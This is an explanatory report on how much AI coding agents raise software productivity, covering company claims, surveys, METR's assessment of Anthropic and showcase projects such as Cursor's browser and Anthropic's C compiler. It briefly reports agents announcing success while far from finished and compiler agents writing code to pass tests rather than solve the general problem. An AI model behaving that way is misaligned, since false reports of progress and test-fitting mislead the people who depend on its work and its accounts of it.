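# Claimed and observed productivity gains from AI coding agents on large software projects

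## How software gets built and what "more productive" can mean

AI coding agents are computer programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write and change other programs. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how many projects use these agents, defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, can use tools and works towards a set goal. The loop separates an agent from a chatbot. The model requests an action, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running the project's tests. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, which may be an error message, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. The loop continues until the work looks finished or the agent gets stuck.

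Companies that sell coding agents say the tools multiply what a software developer produces, and many developers agree. Some also say that agents can build large programs almost alone. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what one counts, because writing code is only part of making software and people use "productivity" for at least five different quantities.

### From request to release

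Suppose a small company sells appointment-booking software to medical clinics. One clinic says its patients would like to cancel visits from the reminder email instead of calling.

A product manager or developer at the company records the request as an issue, an entry in the project's shared to-do list. Colleagues then discuss what to build, such as whether a patient may cancel an hour before the visit and whether the clinic gets a notice. An easy mistake at this stage can take a lot of work to repair, because a vague issue can lead developers to build a button that works well but does the wrong thing.

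Once they agree, a developer takes the issue and writes the code. The company keeps the program's files and their full history in a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. The developer works on a branch, a separate line of the code where errors don't affect the main version, and saves the work as commits, which are sets of related changes with short descriptions. GitHub's guide to this routine recommends one complete change per commit, so that a team can later undo a renamed variable, for example, without losing the new tests. The code may contain bugs at this point, or it may handle the ordinary case but fail for a patient with two appointments on one day.

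The developer then opens a pull request, asking colleagues to look at the branch before it joins the main code. Automatic tests run, and in code review one or more other developers read the changes, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. The request may wait for days if reviewers are busy, and a hurried reviewer may miss a bug. After approval, someone merges the branch into the main code. If another developer has changed the same lines, the two versions conflict and a person has to reconcile them.

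Patients don't get the button until the company puts out a release, a numbered version of the program that its users can run. Clinics will run it on machines and in combinations that nobody tried, and something that worked last month may now fail, which developers call a regression. Upkeep starts the same day. For as long as the button exists, somebody has to answer complaints about it, repair it when the email provider changes its format, and remember to update it when the clinics' cancellation rules change.

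Several of these steps produce things that can be counted. Lines of code make up files, files go into commits, commits into pull requests, and pull requests into projects, which lead to releases. This version of the production chain comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of developers' activity on GitHub. It leaves out the discussion at the start and the upkeep at the end, which are much harder to count. A tool that speeds up one step may not speed up later ones. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one step that reaches a later one, and a bottleneck is a step with too little capacity to handle the work that arrives.

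### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete came first. Demirer and colleagues date the launch of GitHub Copilot, the first such tool to be widely used, to June 2022. Lau and Guo (2025), who surveyed 90 tools in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, start the autocomplete era a year earlier and date a forerunner, Tabnine, to 2019. As the developer types, the tool suggests the next few lines, and the developer accepts them or keeps typing. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, and people still assemble the files, commits and pull requests.

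From the end of 2022, developers also asked ChatGPT and similar chatbots for code and pasted in the answers. Lau and Guo treat 2023 and 2024 as an era of chat. Demirer and colleagues leave chatbots out of their scheme because people use them for so many other things that coding use is hard to isolate.

Interactive agents followed in early 2025. Some, such as those in Cursor and Copilot, work inside the developer's editor; others, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take typed instructions in a command-line window. The agent searches the repository, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again, while the developer watches, approves or redirects. It therefore produces lines and whole files. The developer remains in charge of commits and pull requests, though the agent can help with these too, for example by summarizing the changes.

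On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced an autonomous agent that developers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits in a draft pull request. The developer first hears from it at that point, and can merge the work, ask for revisions or discard it. Autonomous agents thus cover every link from lines to pull requests. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, no generation of tools reaches the last two links, projects and releases.

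These boundaries are loose. Codex and Claude Code can work in either mode, depending on how large a task the developer assigns and how closely they supervise it. Product names don't reliably identify the mode either. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) counts Cursor and early Copilot among the assistants that preceded agents, but both products later added agents, so a result for "Cursor users" is hard to interpret without the date of the data. Code review is also changing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes projects where one AI tool writes a pull request and another, such as CodeRabbit, comments on it line by line, sometimes alongside a human reviewer.

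### Five things people call productivity

**Time per task** is how long a developer needs for a defined piece of work, such as fixing one bug. **Amount of code** is the number of lines, commits or pull requests over some period. **Finished features** are changes that have reached users. Companies often track these in Jira, an issue-tracking program. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses Jira records, counting an issue as resolved once the work is running in the live product and an "epic" as resolved once a whole feature or project is complete. **Software that people use** is measured by customers, downloads or bookings. **Revenue or output per worker** is what economists usually mean by productivity.

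None of these guarantees the next. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues point out in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* that a developer can write a lot of bad code, that good code may have no value to customers, and that customers may love a feature that does nothing for the business. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), whose organization was producing far more AI-written code than before, had no way to convert lines of code into pounds.

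People still count lines of code because lines are easy to count. Beck and Orosz, in *Measuring developer productivity*, divide the work into effort (planning and coding), output (the code and the feature), outcome (what customers do differently) and impact (the money or other value that comes back). The earlier stages are easier to measure, but the temptation to game the measurements is stronger. Profit is hard to divide among individual developers. Beck saw gaming at Facebook with surveys of how developers felt about their work. The surveys were useful until the company condensed them into scores, put the scores into performance reviews and finally made them targets. Managers then began trading good reviews for good scores.

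Invented figures for the booking company illustrate how far the five quantities can diverge. The company has seven developers, who each work 160 hours a month, or 1,120 hours in total. An average change takes 16 hours of work: 4 to write the code and 12 for everything else, from settling the issue to review, release and upkeep. The team therefore completes 70 changes a month, or seven features at ten changes each. Then the developers get a coding agent that halves the time for writing code. A change now takes 14 hours, so the team completes 80 a month. The agent also writes more code per change, 175 lines instead of 100.

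| Quantity, per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code for one change | 4 | 2 | twice as fast |
| Lines of code | 7,000 | 14,000 | +100% |
| Finished features | 7 | 8 | +14% |
| Bookings through the program | 100,000 | 102,000 | +2% |
| Revenue per developer | €14,290 | €14,430 | +1% |

The last two rows barely change because the company was already building the features clinics wanted most, and few clinics asked for the eighth. It brings in five new customers on top of 500, each paying €200 a month. If the agent costs €100 a month per developer, €700 of the extra €1,000 goes to paying for it.

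A developer at this company who reports working twice as fast and an accountant who sees almost no difference are both right, because the developer is describing only the coding. The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If writing code had taken 12 of the 16 hours, halving that time would have raised the number of finished changes by 60%. With the original split, even an agent that wrote code instantly would raise that number by only a third. If the longer code took reviewers one extra hour per change, the team would finish about 75 changes instead of 80, losing half the gain in features.

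### Large projects and usable quality

The booking program is small, while the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, is at the other extreme. Its source had 41.6 million lines at the start of November 2026, of which 31.4 million were code and the rest comments and blank lines, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Its developers have been adding to it since the early 1990s. The release of October 18, 2026 included 18,765 commits from 3,021 people, 807 of them first-time contributors, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*.

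The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* explains that only Linus Torvalds can merge changes into the main version, and with this many changes, no one could inspect them all. For one earlier release, Torvalds personally chose 112 of more than 9,500 changes. The rest came through maintainers, who are each responsible for one part of the kernel and whose judgment he mostly trusts. New features go in during a window of about two weeks, after which developers spend six to ten weeks only on fixes. A feature that misses the window waits for the next cycle, however quickly its author wrote it. Altering a central function also breaks other developers' pending work that relies on the old form, and developers maintain a separate trial version of the kernel partly to catch such conflicts early.

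Older software can also have requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, the booking program might round every appointment to the quarter hour because one hospital's old scheduling system rejects anything else, and the developer who knew this might have left years ago. A newcomer, human or AI, may remove the odd-looking rounding and pass every test, but the hospital's system would then reject some appointments.

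There is no standard threshold for calling a project "large". A reasonable test is whether it is too big for one person to check, has users who depend on its current behaviour, and relies on knowledge that its files do not contain. A weekend project with a single author and no existing users lacks most of these traits, so speed on one is weak evidence about speed on the Linux kernel.

Code of usable quality meets four conditions. It is correct, including in cases the tests don't cover. It is maintainable, so that another developer can understand and change it later. It is secure, so that a stranger cannot, for example, use the cancellation link to read a patient's records. And the project's owners accept it, meaning they want the change and are willing to maintain it. The Linux kernel has an area called staging for code that falls short of this standard. Hardware drivers in staging must at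 least compile, and many already work for users, but each comes with a list of what it still needs before the kernel's developers will move it out of staging. According to the Linux kernel documentation, authors are also expected to keep maintaining their code after it is accepted. For agent-written code, that duty falls to whoever submitted it.

*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends tracking the share of changes that cause failures, how long teams take to recover, security findings, and how often people have to correct the agent's work. Maintainability shows up only over months or years, so a short trial will usually miss it.

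The first question is how much coding agents raise each of the five quantities on large projects, when the code has to be good enough for its owners to keep. The second is how much of any gain in writing code reaches the software that people use and pay for.

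## What companies and developers say they gain

Much of what the public hears about coding agents comes from the companies that sell them, and the figure they give most often is the percentage of a company's code that AI writes. The best-known figure began as a forecast in March 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei added that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to set the conditions it must meet.

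### Forecasts and shares of code

The six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. He had not limited the forecast to Anthropic, and it was wrong for software in general. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses.

The forecast came closer to being true at Anthropic itself. In autumn 2025, news articles reported that Amodei had said AI already wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and thought it untrue. Fortune later judged the forecast largely right for Anthropic, because Claude had written almost all of Cowork, a new Anthropic product. This is weak support for the forecast, since a new product has no existing code to complicate the work.

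Anthropic published better figures on June 4, 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. So Anthropic may still have been short of 90% fourteen months after the forecast. Its leadership puts the share above 90% when it includes scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (October 2026) repeats the 90% figure in an article on the S-1, the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

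Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Companies calculate such shares differently. In 2024, Google's researchers measured how many of the characters developers typed or accepted came from AI suggestions, while Anthropic's 80% refers to merged code. No published measurement supported Amodei's forecast. Anthropic's later figure is based on a count, and the company published it with a quarterly chart of code per person since 2021, but outsiders cannot repeat the count because the codebase is private.

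Amazon's best-known claim came in August 2024, when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that its coding assistant, Amazon Q, had cut the work of moving an application to a newer version of Java from about 50 developer-days to a few hours. Amazon estimated the total saving at 4,500 developer-years. At 250 working days a year and 50 days per upgrade, that equals about 22,500 upgrades. Jassy did not publish the calculation, but Amazon seems to have assumed that people would otherwise have done every upgrade by hand. Companies often put off such upgrades for years because they take so much work. The upgrades have real value, but they freed 4,500 developer-years for other work only if Amazon would otherwise have spent that time on them.

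### Why a share of code is not a productivity figure

Suppose the seven developers at the booking company write 7,000 lines a month by hand, and a year later AI writes 90% of the code. The monthly total could still be 7,000 lines, with the developers typing 700 of them, or it could be 70,000, ten times as much, with the developers still typing 7,000.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how long the work took. A developer who spends the morning explaining a change to an agent and the afternoon correcting the result has produced code that is entirely AI-written, perhaps more slowly than by hand. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a computer's chip, have written nearly all such instructions for decades, and nobody would measure a programmer's output by that share.

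In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that about 30% of the company's code used AI suggestions. He also estimated that AI had raised engineering velocity, the speed at which its engineers get work done, by about 10%. The 10% figure is the one relevant to productivity.

Newer figures give the share of whole pieces of work instead of lines. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is a stronger claim about what the model can do, but like the share of lines, it doesn't show whether the company gets more done. A company could hand over a quarter of its projects and finish more of them, or finish the same number while people do something else.

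### What developers and firms tell surveys

Google, which sells coding tools, runs DORA, a research program on software teams. In *How are developers using AI?*, Salva (2025) announced the program's 2025 results on September 23, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals worldwide. According to Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report*, 90% of them used AI, many for around two hours a day. Over 80% said it had made them more productive, and 59% said it had improved the quality of their code. Only 24% put much trust in what it produced.

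Respondents had to decide for themselves what "productive" meant. Developers are also poor judges of their own speed with AI, as the timed experiments later in this report found. And because agents were only a few months old in mid-2025, many of the answers probably concern autocomplete and chat rather than agents.

DORA's researchers also checked whether people who used more AI worked in teams that delivered software better. They looked at throughput (how quickly and how often a team gets changes to its users) and instability (how often those changes fail and need unplanned repairs). In the 2024 edition, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In the 2025 edition, heavier AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability.

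Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the team now measures changes in standard deviations, which show how far a group is from the average relative to the usual spread of answers, so the new figures don't translate into percentages. Harvey called the result "not a huge improvement" but "decidedly an improvement". The survey can't establish that AI caused it, because a team with good automatic tests and quick reviews may both adopt AI sooner and deliver faster. DORA itself interprets the findings to mean that AI amplifies a team's existing habits, good or bad.

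Companies report much less benefit from AI than developers do. In *The state of AI in 2026*, which the consulting firm McKinsey published in August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The question covered every use of AI, from customer service to marketing, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents in particular, and even a tiny effect counted. Still, it doesn't contradict the developer survey.

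### Eight times the code at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about its own gains than most companies, and its staff have been among the heaviest users of agents. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

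The eightfold rise and the 80% share are also hard to reconcile. If each engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes a little over 80% of it, the rest could be as much as 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Yet one employee told the company they had not written any code for about five months. Perhaps some staff still write a great deal, or perhaps the count credits people with code an agent wrote. The share depends heavily on how a company decides who wrote a line.

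Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate how much more research eight times the code brings, and warned that colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026). He starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economics formula for output that needs two inputs, here code and everything else a researcher does. If code output rises by a factor of M, coding used to take a share β of working time, and the other work does not speed up, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of M to the power β. With M at 8 and β at one half, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

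The formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, the economists' measure of how easily code can replace other work. Kwa varied it from 0.5, where each kind of work depends on the other, to 2, where one replaces the other fairly easily, and the result ranged only from 2.75 to 2.91. At 0.5, researchers would move time from coding to other work, raising output there, so agents would have to make coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times the code. At 2, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, and agents would need to make it only 4.8 times faster. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold.

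The quality of the extra lines matters much more. In a METR experiment from early 2025, the same ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI as on tasks without it, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Agents may also speed up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, far more than code that a training run depends on. The table shows how the estimate changes. Its first three rows are Kwa's, and the last applies the same formula to the booking company's split of 4 hours of coding out of 16.

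| Assumptions about the eightfold rise | Gain in a person's output |
|---|---|
| Coding was half the job, and new lines are worth as much as old ones | 2.8 times |
| Coding was half the job, and AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| As in the row above, and AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same function | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Coding was a quarter of the job, and new lines are worth as much as old ones | 1.7 times |

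Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 for coding agents alone. The one-half share for coding time is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. A lower share would remove much of the gain, as the last row shows. The estimate could also be too low, because it doesn't count any AI speedup outside coding.

Another reason for caution is that people write more code when it takes less effort. Kwa's colleagues at METR would not have built a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redone a whole statistical method for a single check, if they had to do it by hand. Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. As with Amazon's Java upgrades, the fixes are useful, but nobody was going to spend that long on them.

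Anthropic's employees report larger gains than Kwa, and their figures are rising. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported on average that Claude helped with 60% of their work and raised their productivity by 50%. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, than they would have produced without any AI on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The question excluded extra work that people took on because AI had made it easier, but Anthropic still expected the real gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February 2026 risk report, and thought that survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

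A company study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), relies less on opinion. It followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. Following individuals avoids one selection effect, that the most productive people may also be the keenest users, but something else could have changed at the company at the same time. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so people built tools to monitor the agents instead. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck.

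### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these figures come from Anthropic or its staff. The closest outside look at them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

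METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but did not time anyone's work. It used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

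When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Its researchers said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would distort the comparison. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

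METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken at face value, this means AI accounts for a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not explain the acceleration. It thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

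Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal and identify which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but couldn't describe the evidence itself. The finding is therefore much more reliable than a company's own claim, but less reliable than a study whose data others can inspect.

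Anthropic's public statements were, if anything, more modest. In April 2026 it described AI's effect as "well short of" a lasting doubling of its pace. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic may have been cautious because its safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

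### Why a laboratory differs from an ordinary firm

A speed-up of 1.9 in model progress does not mean that Anthropic's staff work 1.9 times as fast, because better models also depend on computing power for training and experiments. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if better methods alone account for the speed-up, those methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. If experiments depend equally on staff and compute, the staff would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, and notes that Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about twelve times.

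The match is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the formula. Kwa cites another sensible one that gives staff slightly more weight than compute. Under that formula, doubling overall progress takes only 3.5 times the output per researcher, rather than 10 times. Neither formula tests the employees' own estimate.

An ordinary software company would struggle to get the same results. Anthropic's staff use its strongest models before customers can, and the company's oldest code dates from 2021. Much of that code is for experiments and doesn't need to last once they have produced an answer, whereas the booking company has to keep its cancellation button working for years. A lab can also always use another experiment, but the clinics had little use for an eighth feature.

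METR's evidence also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. The test scores behind the 1.9 figure measure how capable Anthropic's models have become, not how much useful software its engineers have finished. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that judgment is about research on models, whereas Wilmers and colleagues found that employees already can't keep up with what their agents write.

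## Showcase projects built by agents

In a showcase project, a company or developer has agents write a whole program and then publishes the code. This makes the project easier to check than Anthropic's figures, since nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the code behind them. Like a medical case report of one patient's surprising recovery, a showcase project proves that such a result is possible, but readers don't learn how many similar attempts failed.

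### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, published the best-known showcase on January 14, 2026. Wilson Lin, one of its engineers, had started a web browser as a side project the previous November to find out how far the newest models could get. A browser is an enormous program, but public standards describe what it should do, and anyone can see on the screen how well it works. In the announcement, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch" and had produced over a million lines of code.

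Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" and that agents had run for a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, counted over 6 million views of the post. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest general model.

A month later, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described the earlier failed attempts. A single agent wrote a detailed plan, lost track of it and kept announcing success when it was far from finished. Lin then tried many equal agents that chose their own work from a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two would take the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as one to three would have. They also kept to small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible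 for the hard ones.

The version that worked gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and wrote tasks. Each worker carried out one task and ignored everything else. At the end of a cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Lin eventually removed the judge because the agents followed their instructions to the end well enough without it. Lin also let planners assign subplanners to parts of the browser. Each worker had its own copy of the repository and sent its planner the finished work with a written report.

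Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026), a software developer who uses that name online, reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code did not compile. Trying to build the browser produced 34 errors, and none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. GitHub's automatic checks on the project were also failing, though some of those failures came from mistakes in the checks' configuration files. Cursor had not provided build instructions or named a version that worked. embedding-shapes conceded that Lin's post never said outright that the browser worked, but thought it left readers with that impression.

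Cursor then added instructions and got the code to build. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, followed the instructions within days, and a browser window opened. He was very impressed with the results, which he showed in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's. Google's home page was legible, with a huge plus sign near the search button. Willison's own site looked mostly right, except that a closing quotation mark appeared several times.

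Lin attributes the failed builds to his decision to let agents commit code with small errors. When he had required every commit to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole project, because many agents would drop their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Once he allowed small errors, other agents usually fixed them a few commits later, and the number of errors stayed low and steady. If he is right, many individual commits would fail to build even when the project was doing well. A hundred commits is also a small sample, equal to six minutes of work at the peak rate Lin reported, about 1,000 commits an hour.

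So embedding-shapes was probably wrong to suspect that the browser had never run, but was right about what Cursor had published. Lin wrote that a system like this needs a final clean-up before each release, and Cursor had evidently announced the browser without one. Some developers who read the project's history suspected that people, not agents, had made the last repairs. Lin credits the agents with "the vast majority" of the commits, which leaves open who made those repairs.

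"Without human intervention" needs a similar qualification. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, Lin said the system had run on its own for about a week, and that nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it. But people rewrote the instructions between runs. When Lin told the agents to implement the web standards, they went deep into features that hardly any website uses, and they neglected speed until he demanded it and enforced time limits. An early version had a basic design that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on his own specification. He put the whole project at about three weeks, during which an engineer watched the results and changed the instructions.

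The published numbers are imprecise in other ways. Lin's first post mentions hundreds of agents, but in the interview he gave a peak of about 2,000. Both figures could be right if the first describes one machine, since each machine ran about 300 agents and Cursor used several machines. Cursor did not publish the cost, only that the agents had used trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. During the interview, Lin showed one machine working on the code for styling pages. After 46 hours, its agents had sent 12.9 billion tokens to the models and received 514 million back.

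#### How much of it was new

Truell also said that the agents had written from scratch the part that draws web pages, along with their own engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. Developers checked the project's list of outside libraries and found some from Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla began. The list also included Taffy, which positions things on a page for two common kinds of layout, and QuickJS, which runs JavaScript.

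R&D World concluded that the code used the Servo engine. This seems overstated, because the borrowed Servo libraries read a web page's text and style rules but don't draw anything. Willison thought the odd mistakes on the screen were evidence that the agents had not wrapped an existing engine, which would not have made them. According to Red Hot Cyber's *A working browser built with AI using 3 million lines of code* (2026), Lin rejected the charge and said that the agents were developing the drawing, text and JavaScript systems within the project.

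Lin accepted part of the criticism, though. He had told the agents to build from scratch but had not listed the libraries they must not use. One agent brought in QuickJS as a stopgap because others had not finished the project's own JavaScript engine. Another had switched JavaScript off, so the demonstration had to use pages that work without it. In a later run, Lin listed the forbidden libraries, and he reports that this solved the problem. "From scratch" therefore fairly described much of the drawing code but was an overstatement for the browser as a whole.

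The browser's size is uncertain. Lin gives over one million lines of code, Truell gives over three million, and Willison later gave about 1.6 million lines of Rust, the language the agents used. The counts probably differ in whether they include copied libraries and files in other languages, and in when they were made. Whichever is right, a high count is not much of an achievement. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer and a critic cited by Red Hot Cyber, found the code badly bloated, since Servo and Ladybird, another independent browser, each do far more with around a million lines.

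embedding-shapes then made the same point by building a browser. Over three days, this one developer directed a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 20,000 lines of Rust and used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison (2026) ran it on his own site and found everything in the right place except for one missing picture. The comparison is a little unfair to Cursor, whose agents were attempting a much larger part of the web standards, but on a simple page 80 times as much code made no visible difference. The skill of the person steering may have mattered more than the number of agents. Willison had taken FastRender for the first real example of thousands of agents doing what nothing else could, and now wrote that he was still waiting for "concrete evidence" that such swarms were worthwhile.

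Cursor never meant people to use FastRender. Jonas Nelle, another of its engineers, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", and Lin wrote in July that it had fallen "far short of polished software". The system that ran the agents outlasted the browser, and in February Cursor offered a version of that system to paying customers in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*.

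### Anthropic's C compiler

On February 5, 2026, three weeks after Cursor's announcement, Anthropic published a project with a more precise goal. Its researcher Nicholas Carlini had asked 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. They worked for two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* put the cost at $20,000 in model usage fees over nearly 2,000 sessions. The resulting compiler, 100,000 lines of Rust, could build a working Linux 6.9 for three chip families and compile other large programs, such as the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis.

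Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he built everything around it, including the tests and the feedback the agents received about their errors. This work mattered a great deal when the agents tried to compile the kernel. On small test programs, each agent could pick a different failing test. The kernel was a single test, so all 16 agents met the same error, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard free C compiler, and a random few with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to start, the fault had to be in those few files, so each agent could look for a different bug in a different part of the kernel.

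This help came from a finished compiler that does the same job, and few software projects have a finished equivalent to compare themselves with. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical test on the hardware website Chips and Cheese, made the same point deadpan, saying that people's only work had been to prompt the agents, keep them running and set up "a very robust test suite".

Carlini was open about the compiler's limits, and the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) also includes a caveat. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires running a little code in an old 16-bit format. The new compiler could not produce that code, so it called GCC for that part. The demonstration also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own versions still had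 bugs. The programs the new compiler produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all its optimizations switched off.

Outsiders confirmed most of this within days. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a benchmark published on February 8, compared the two compilers on real programs. The new compiler used 5.9 times as much memory as GCC to compile SQLite and took 1.3 times as long. *CCC vs GCC* also found that the setting meant to make programs faster had no effect, and that the output lacked the information developers need to trace bugs. At first the compiler failed on "Hello World", the one-line program that beginners write, because it looked for the standard files in the wrong place. The fault was small and easy to repair, but the first ordinary user would have found it within a minute, and the compiler had gone through two weeks of testing without any users.

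Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, the main rivals to GCC, reviewed the compiler's code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He judged it "a competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but saw signs that the agents had written some parts to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem. He took the project as evidence that agents automate the writing of code, which makes the design and long-term maintenance of a program more important.

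Carlini chose the task to find the limit of what models could just barely do, and did not present the compiler as a replacement for GCC. He also reported failed attempts by earlier Claude models at the same task, which few showcases do. He found that the first Opus 4 models could hardly produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but its compiler still could not build large real programs.

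### A database from its manual

In July 2026, Cursor retried a task its earlier system had struggled with, building a copy of SQLite, the small database program inside most phones and web browsers. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a much better test than the browser project had been. The agents had to write the program in Rust using only SQLite's 835 pages of documentation. Cursor graded the result on database tests that the agents did not know existed, and people then read the code to look for shortcuts.

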